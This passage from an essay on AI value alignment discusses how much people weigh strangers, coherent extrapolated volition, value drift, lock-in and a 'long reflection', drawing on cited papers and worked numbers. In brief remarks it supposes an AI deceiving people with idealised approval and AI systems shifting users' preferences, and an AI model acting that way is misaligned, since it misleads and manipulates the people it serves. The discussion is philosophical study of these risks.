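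The way people settle disagreements can also endanger those who care about strangers. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a flaw in one bargaining scheme, in which each person has an equal chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If talks fail, the others face an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give up everything in return for a promise that nobody will create the hell. Concern for strangers makes people easier to threaten, because they will make concessions to protect others as well as themselves.

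### Who decides what counts as ideal?

All these proposals need an account of which changes improve a person's judgement. Suppose that a year's work in a refugee camp would convince Mira that strangers matter nearly as much as her daughter, while a year of looking after the widow would convince her that they matter very little. Both years would teach her only true things. A moral realist can say that the better year is the one that brings her closer to the truth about strangers. An antirealist who defines good values as the ones an ideal Mira would hold can't say this, because on that definition there is no right answer until we have decided what would make her ideal.

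One reply is that the ideal Mira should have both experiences, and every other one as well. But the order might still matter, and a mind that had lived everybody's life and read every book would hardly resemble her. It might devote itself to a project she couldn't understand. If it told her to stop buying nets for the sake of that project, she could reasonably wonder whether it understood more than she did or had become somebody else, in which case it might not be an authority on what she ought to want.

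Mira could choose the procedure herself, by her present standards. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were works partly this way. But she may wish to be both kinder to strangers and more loyal to her village, and then her wishes about her own character conflict as much as her other values do. It is also unclear why those wishes should take priority. Suppose she loves her daughter more than any stranger and wishes she didn't. That wish is one more attitude, and it may have come from the same school as the film.

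She might also be wrong about how to reflect. We could ask which procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, but that is circular. A procedure that made her impartial would probably leave her glad she had gone through it, and so would one that made her a miser. More checks help only up to a point, since someone could always ask for another thousand years of thought or another panel to review the last one.

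A defender can hope that most sensible procedures lead to roughly the same place. Even if they don't, their results may overlap a good deal. Few of the people Mira might become would want to torture strangers for fun, so she can safely treat that as a mistake without knowing exactly how much weight she would end up giving strangers. On other questions, she can treat her possible future selves as advisers, some more trustworthy than others. She would still have to decide which to listen to, and in doing so she would partly be choosing what kind of person to become.

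How much she should defer to them also depends on how sure she is. Someone with no settled view about strangers can learn a lot from reflection and has little to lose. The grandmother, however, is certain she was right to help the widow. If she changed her mind on reflection, for reasons that depended on the order in which she had considered things, she would lose something she cared about without gaining anything she could recognise as knowledge.

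### Would people agree?

Yudkowsky expects idealised reflection to produce some agreement because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thinks humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years. If past moral change came mostly from learning, concern for strangers would probably keep growing as people learned more.

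Sceptics doubt that concern for strangers grew mostly through learning, since accident played a large part in how feelings evolved, which cultures succeeded and where philosophers' arguments led. An optimist can answer that progress mixed with random drift still improves values on average. Suppose that values improve by 1 point in each generation, and that drift typically moves them by another 5 points either way. The chance that they are worse than at the start is about 16 per cent after 25 generations and about 2 per cent after 100. But this assumes that progress continues regardless of drift, and drift could damage the habits of argument and inquiry that produce the progress.

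CEV doesn't depend entirely on this dispute, because it would model individual minds rather than only extend historical trends. Arbital warns against asking what people will believe in a thousand years, since by then they might have ruined their brains while trying to improve them. But history is still the best evidence we have of what happens when people learn more and argue for longer, and its record on the treatment of strangers includes both the slave trade and its abolition.

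Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), a team based mostly at Google DeepMind, make the most direct attack on the hope that reflection would bring agreement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they argue that humanity may have no hidden common volition to find. They draw on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguished the "thick" morality of a particular culture, with its detailed duties and customs, from the "thin" principles that many cultures share. People don't experience their own morality as a shared core with local additions. A grandmother may feel her duty to a widow, her duty to the village saint and her duty not to murder in much the same way, and be unable to tell which of them a stranger would recognise.

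In a second paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy…*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would end up agreeing. They argue that some disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. The global survey of universalism supports them on education, since graduates were more universalist than other people in rich Western countries and less so in poorer ones. But no university comes close to the conditions Yudkowsky imagines, so this evidence can make agreement look less likely without ruling it out.

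Yudkowsky also claims less than his critics suggest. He allows that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case CEV should fail visibly and do nothing. The 2025 paper lists Rawls's method among its examples of the search for a single correct answer, but Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same reflective equilibrium. The criticism applies best to anyone who is confident that Mira and her grandmother would agree in the end.

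Leibo and colleagues would stop looking for shared values and ask how people can live together without them. They rely on laws, courts, customs and habits of compromise, which let people cooperate even when they disagree about almost everything. This seems sensible for Mira and her grandmother, who share a village. It is less useful to a child abroad, who doesn't live with either of them and has no court in which to bring a claim. Institutions that keep the peace may do little for people who have no power to disrupt it. Leibo and colleagues do mention widely shared condemnation of war crimes, but that again protects strangers from harm more than it gets them help.

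Another response is to make some requirements independent of what anyone wants. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", so the AI would deceive people if an idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception. The paper proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because these make almost any goal easier to achieve. Concern for strangers wouldn't qualify on those grounds, since plenty of people achieve their goals without it. It would be one of the values above the floor, about which, according to the paper, people will probably keep disagreeing.

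However, people can agree on some things without agreeing on everything. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that CEV neither requires nor produces complete agreement, and gives the example of two people who each want an apple when there are two apples. Similarly, people who give strangers different weights can still agree on what to do. Suppose that after long reflection three people give a stranger weights of 0.05, 0.3 and 1, compared with someone close. All three will favour helping the stranger whenever it does more than 20 times as much good as helping someone close. Below 20 times, the person with a weight of 0.05 will object, and below about 3.3 times, so will the person with a weight of 0.3.

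Even the grandmother, who gives strangers a weight of 0.002, would agree to help a stranger at her own daughter's expense if the stranger gained more than 500 times what her daughter lost. That rarely happens in her village, where money always has other uses. An AI powerful enough to carry out CEV might be able to end malaria while taking almost nothing from anyone, and then nobody who gave strangers any positive weight would have a reason to refuse. The commenter on Arbital accepts that growing wealth could settle most conflicts among people who just want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their wishes for it will compete for resources however rich everyone becomes.

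## Which changes a reflective process should keep

However carefully Mira reflects, she has to start from her current values, which earlier changes produced. A process that takes those values as given accepts the difference between her and her grandmother before any reflection begins. Another process might undo some past changes, or test them and keep only those that pass. A reflective process could follow at least six different rules. Any of them could give a sensible answer about Mira by luck, so it helps to try them on two other changes.

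Suppose newspapers in Mira's country report that a neighbouring state is about to invade. People become afraid of foreigners in general, and the weight they typically give a child on another continent falls from 0.02 to 0.005. The reports turn out to be false, but the weight stays at 0.005. A pound spent abroad does thirty times as much good as one spent next door, but it now counts for only 0.15, compared with 0.2 next door, so people like Mira stop buying nets.

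The other change concerns the dead. The grandmother's family used to leave food on their ancestors' graves every November and pay for prayers, because they thought they owed it to the dead. Mira's generation has stopped. They don't believe food or prayers help the dead, and they no longer think a promise to a dead person is very binding.

The rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | Wider concern for strangers | Narrower concern after the scare | End of duties to ancestors |
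|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the evolved baseline | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline | Depends on the baseline |
| Freeze present values | Keep | Keep, if the freeze comes after the scare | Keep |
| Accept whatever came last | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Keep what learning and argument produced, and discard what fear, fatigue or status produced | Keep in part | Discard | Keep in part |
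| Keep what informed people on both sides of the change would endorse | Keep a little of it | Discard | Keep in part |
| Keep what would happen again if history started over | Depends on where history restarts | Keep | Uncertain |

### Going back or standing still

Someone who thinks culture has distorted people's values might want to restore the ones evolution gave them, but they would have to choose a date. Natural selection acted on foragers living in small bands 50,000 years ago and on farmers living in villages 5,000 years ago. Much earlier, males among our ancestors may have routinely killed infants. We reject that period as a baseline only because we disapprove of killing infants.

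Choosing a date wouldn't be enough either. On Buchanan and Powell's theory, people evolved to give outsiders more weight when life seems safe and less when it seems dangerous. Mira in her safe country and her neighbours after the scare could therefore both be at the baseline already. To say that one of them has departed from it, we would have to decide which conditions are normal, and someone who picks the dangers of the Stone Age has already chosen to give strangers little weight. The baseline for ancestors is just as unclear. People have buried their dead for tens of thousands of years, but the graves don't show what they thought they owed the dead.

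Freezing present values avoids this search, since we can find out what people care about now. But the present has no special standing. A freeze in 1700 would have preserved the slave trade, and a freeze just after the scare would make the weight of 0.005 permanent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, call a future locked into the values of twenty-first-century humans "outright dystopian", and ask readers to imagine that morality had stopped changing thousands of years ago. Many people today also hope to learn from their mistakes, so a freeze would override one of the values it was supposed to protect. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, doesn't object to writing down values for an AI to follow, but thinks the danger begins when nobody can revise them.

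Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what happens if AI assistants hold people to their past values. In simplified form, a person's values V change at each step by

α(M − V) + w(E − V),

where M is the assistant's record of what the person used to value, E is the set of values that suits present conditions, and α and w are the strengths of the two pulls. If the record never changed, V would settle at (αM + wE)/(α + w). With α three times as large as w, the person would get only a quarter of the way from their old values to the ones that suit them now. In the full model the record gradually catches up, so the assistant delays the change rather than preventing it. The stronger its pull, the worse people did in the simulations.

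But the model treats E as the right place to be. If E moved towards hostility to foreigners after the scare, an assistant that kept Mira from moving with it would be protecting her, but the model would still score her as badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish useful from harmful drift, and that attachment to past values may protect people when support for human rights is eroding.

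Accepting whatever values people held last would give them no such protection. A government that wanted to stop sending aid could start a scare, and the process would endorse the values that resulted. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that widespread use of AI may make people more willing to accept AI systems that act on their own. A system that always adopted people's latest values would then treat the effects of its own influence as evidence of what they want.

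The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose work Tomašev and colleagues discuss, thinks that a person whose values change should choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. We could use the same method to find a compromise within a family. If Mira and her grandmother counted equally, a child abroad would have a weight of 0.011, and the money would still go to nets (0.33 against 0.2). If the grandmother counted for more than about 74 per cent, the money would go to the widow. But we can use this method only after deciding how much the past should count, which is most of what the two women disagree about.

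### Sorting changes by their causes

It seems more promising to ask what produced each change. Concern narrowed after the scare because of false reports and fear, so we can discard that change. We can keep the part of the change about ancestors that came from no longer believing that prayers help them. The other part, the weaker sense of obligation to the dead, is harder to judge, because somebody may have argued for it or families may simply have moved to cities, too far from the graves. We would keep the change in Mira that came from what she learned nursing foreign patients and discard the change that came from the charity's film.

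Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest a similar standard for AI systems that influence what people want. People should endorse the resulting changes on reflection, and the changes should rest on good information and not come from manipulation. They also note that schools and other institutions shape people's values on purpose, for example by teaching fairness. So the fact that somebody set out to change Mira's values doesn't alone disqualify the change.

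If we discarded every change in which status played a part, we might have little left. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum essay, describes morality in practice as "a kind of status game". Some people surely signed petitions against the slave trade because their respectable neighbours had, but that is no reason to bring the trade back. We could instead ask what supports a value now, rather than what first produced it. Opposition to slavery has survived much argument since those petitions. But people are also good at finding arguments for what they already believe, and Mira's frightened neighbours will have found some for distrusting foreigners.

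We also need to agree on what counts as learning. Someone who thinks relationships are reasons to care more about some people than others will regard even a clever argument for impartiality as mistaken, and will say that anyone it persuades has drifted rather than learned. The rule works well for the scare, because everyone can check whether an army was coming, but less well for Mira, because part of the dispute is over which arguments are good.

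### Change of mind or noise

Even over two weeks, it can be hard to tell learning from fatigue. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and drinking before diagnosis. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions.

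When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice was hard, and slightly less consistent when they took longer to decide. The researchers also trained AI models to predict the answers. Depending on the method, the predictions were wrong 5 to 16 percentage points more often for the people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable.

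These percentages don't show who changed their mind. Someone who attended all five sessions answered each repeated comparison ten times. She would be 80 per cent consistent if she chose differently by mistake on the third and seventh occasions, but also if she chose one patient eight times and then the other twice, perhaps because she had thought of something new. Someone who switched for good after the fifth answer would score 50 per cent, the same as we would expect from tossing a coin, though this may be the clearest change of mind of the three.

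Keswani and colleagues therefore also estimated how much each person relied on each feature in each session. Some people relied on fewer features over time. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. The researchers think an AI should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. In their view, whether it should follow the earlier answer, the later one or an average depends on why the answer changed. A record of choices can't show this, so they recommend asking people for their reasons.

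That would help, although people don't always know their own reasons. The study was also short, and the participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions. Still, if researchers who watched someone make hundreds of choices can't tell whether she learned something or got tired, a historian will find it much harder to say why a whole country's views changed over two centuries.

### Asking both sides, or running history again

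We could also tell Mira and her grandmother everything relevant and keep only the changes both would endorse. This test works well for the scare, because most people on either side of it would reject the change once they knew the reports were false. The ancestors might release their descendants from leaving them food if they learned that the food did them no good, though they might still want someone to remember them.

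The two women would probably agree on only a small increase in concern for strangers. But this result depends on which of them came first. Suppose instead that an earlier generation gave strangers a weight of 0.02 and a later one 0.002. Mira would refuse to endorse the change, so 0.02 would stand. The same two people with the same information would produce opposite results, because requiring both to agree protects the earlier values. Slaveholders could have blocked abolition in this way, unless we assume that no informed person would defend slavery.

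We would also have to decide who belongs to each side. The child abroad has more at stake than either woman and would certainly endorse the wider concern. If we count the child's view, we treat strangers as people with a claim to be heard, which is close to what Mira believes, but if we don't, we leave the decision to the people who would have to give something up.

Another test is whether a change would happen again if history started over, but this test seems unreliable. If concern for strangers would have widened in nearly every version of history, it would look less like an accident of medieval marriage law. However, people would also panic about foreigners in nearly every version, so we would have to keep the effects of such panics too. And if Christopher Brown is right that British abolitionism owed a good deal to the American Revolution, we might have to give up abolition, because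 it might not have happened without the Revolution.

The answer also depends on the date we restart from. From 1950, with rich countries and international charities already in place, something like Mira's nets would appear almost every time. From 10,000 years ago, nobody knows whether it would. Nor do we know whether duties to the dead would fade wherever people became rich and moved to cities, since many families in Japan still visit their ancestors' graves every summer. Recurrence is better evidence if we know its cause. If many societies separately found the same good argument for caring about strangers, their agreement would be some evidence that the concern is worth keeping, but the main reason to keep it would be the argument itself.

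Designers of AI systems face a similar difficulty. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways an AI could serve people whose preferences change, partly because of the AI. Each either risks allowing influence that people wouldn't want or makes the AI too cautious to be practical.

### When an argument threatens a value

A process that responds to arguments can also be misled by bad ones. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) ask what a powerful AI should do about the claim that evolution discredits some human values. They think we can't keep such arguments from it, since a capable AI would find them or work them out. If it first met them after training, its values might change in ways nobody had tested.

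Training an AI to accept the arguments is also risky. It might learn, correctly in their view, to discard hostility to outsiders because of its tribal origins, and then discard the importance of friends and family, which has similar origins. If evolution had thoroughly shaped what people like the grandmother believe about insiders and outsiders, designers might also decide to leave out those people's preferences altogether.

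Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, as long as people can correct it later. A safe AI could become dangerous by accepting a bad debunking argument, and accepting a good one wouldn't fix an AI that was already dangerous. They compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from most mistakes but must not adopt a goal that destroys its whole future.

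To get this caution, they suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only if most or all of its members agree. Their example has three members: a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a follower of common sense. If each had a 10 per cent chance of accepting a bad argument, and their errors were independent, all three would accept it one time in a thousand. If each had an 80 per cent chance of recognising a good argument, all three would do so 51 per cent of the time. The parliament would miss about half of the improvements but avoid nearly all of the disasters. However, copies of one model might share their errors, and if they always erred together, the chance of all three accepting a bad argument would still be 10 per cent.

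The proposal depends on inaction being the safer mistake, and Dale and Saad admit that it isn't always. Their examples are combat and motorway driving, where doing nothing can be fatal. Doing nothing can also be fatal in a famine. If a parliament started with the grandmother's values and couldn't agree to change them, keeping them would seem cautious to the village, but the people in the famine would go hungry.

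### Keeping the question open

If we can't trust any of the rules to sort past changes correctly, it makes sense to keep our choices open to revision. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that this may soon become harder. He discusses *lock-in*, in which a wide range of possible values shrinks to a few and almost certainly never widens again. Past rulers died and couldn't choose what their successors would care about. With advanced AI, a government could have machines enforce a constitution indefinitely and keep copies of the original system to check that later versions hadn't deviated from it.

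MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' values. People who could design their descendants might lose this source of progress. Mira would be helping a widow today if her grandmother had been able to choose what the family cared about. Mira's own grandchildren would likewise never learn what was wrong with her priorities if she could choose theirs.

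Lock-in can happen in stages. A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would total 10,230 years. If the government had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the plan works only if its hold on power is very secure from the start or keeps getting more secure. MacAskill expects better technology to make it more secure.

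MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as dividing up other star systems. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats this as one version of a broader aim, a society well placed to reach a very good future without yet knowing what that future looks like. Such a society would keep many options open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. His main reason is that past utopias look terrible to us, and ours would probably look terrible to our descendants. But earlier utopias would also look terrible to later generations if values had only changed at random.

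*For A Deep Reflection* argues more modestly that AI will probably become much better at making decisions, so we should wait for that improvement before we decide anything that will affect the universe for billions of years.

### When to fix a value in place

MacAskill also gives the case against openness. To someone who cares about freedom, it may seem reckless to leave a future society free to become fascist. A small model shows when this worry should win. Suppose that in each generation a society with a mistaken value has a chance f of correcting it, and a society with the right value has a chance l of losing it. In the long run, the society will have the right value a share

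f / (f + l)

of the time. If f is 10 per cent and l is 4 per cent, that is 71 per cent. People who are 60 per cent sure of a value should then leave it open, and people who are 95 per cent sure should fix it in place. (An antirealist can take the "right" value to be the one that people would endorse on reflection.)

This suggests treating different parts of our concern for strangers differently. We can be very sure that nobody should buy and sell foreigners, so we have good reason to make that rule hard to repeal. We are much less sure whether a child abroad should have a weight of 0.02 or 0.2, so we should leave that open. The danger is that people overestimate how sure they ought to be, as many slaveholders did when they were certain that slavery was right. If people who feel 95 per cent sure have been right only 60 per cent of the time, we should put the chance that they are right at 60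 per cent.

Slowing every change wouldn't help in the long run, because halving both f and l leaves the share at 71 per cent. A better safeguard would block losses more than corrections. For instance, a country could ban the repeal of any protection for foreigners until two years after an invasion scare. By then the panic would probably have passed, but a sound argument for repeal would still be sound. If the delay halved l and left f unchanged, the share would rise to 83 per cent.

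### What waiting costs

A long reflection could cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, reports that supporters have suggested it might last for centuries, tens of thousands of years or even a million years. He expects that people would get used to a world of discussion and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, he warns, a small group could veto every proposal and it might never end. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that holding back material progress for so long could damage people's ability to reason and to improve morally. Values would keep changing in the meantime, and concern for strangers might fade before anyone reached a conclusion about it, so the reflection would start from whatever concern remained.

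The people who choose to wait are also unlikely to be the ones who suffer most from the delay. MacAskill asks whether we should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow down and invest in wisdom and security. Suppose that a disease kills 1,000 children abroad every day and that a faster programme would end it a year sooner. Under the slower programme, 365,000 more children die. The less people care about strangers, the less bad it seems to spend that year discussing how much strangers matter. At Mira's weight of 0.02, the deaths are as bad as losing 7,300 children as close to her as her daughter. At her grandmother's weight the equivalent is 730, and after the scare it is 1,825.

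Supporters can answer that only irreversible decisions need to wait. People can buy malaria nets before deciding the future of the galaxy, and a society that later came round to the grandmother's view could stop buying them. This is a good answer as long as the two kinds of decision can be separated. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives a reason to doubt that they can, because reducing the risk of catastrophe often conflicts with keeping moral options open. For example, an AI that could end malaria next year might also let its owners fix their values permanently.

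Even where the decisions are separate, a reversible policy can have irreversible results. Mira can cancel her donation whenever she likes, but if a child dies while she is deciding, a later decision to help comes too late for that child. If she later concludes that her grandmother was right, the widow will already have gone a winter without heat.
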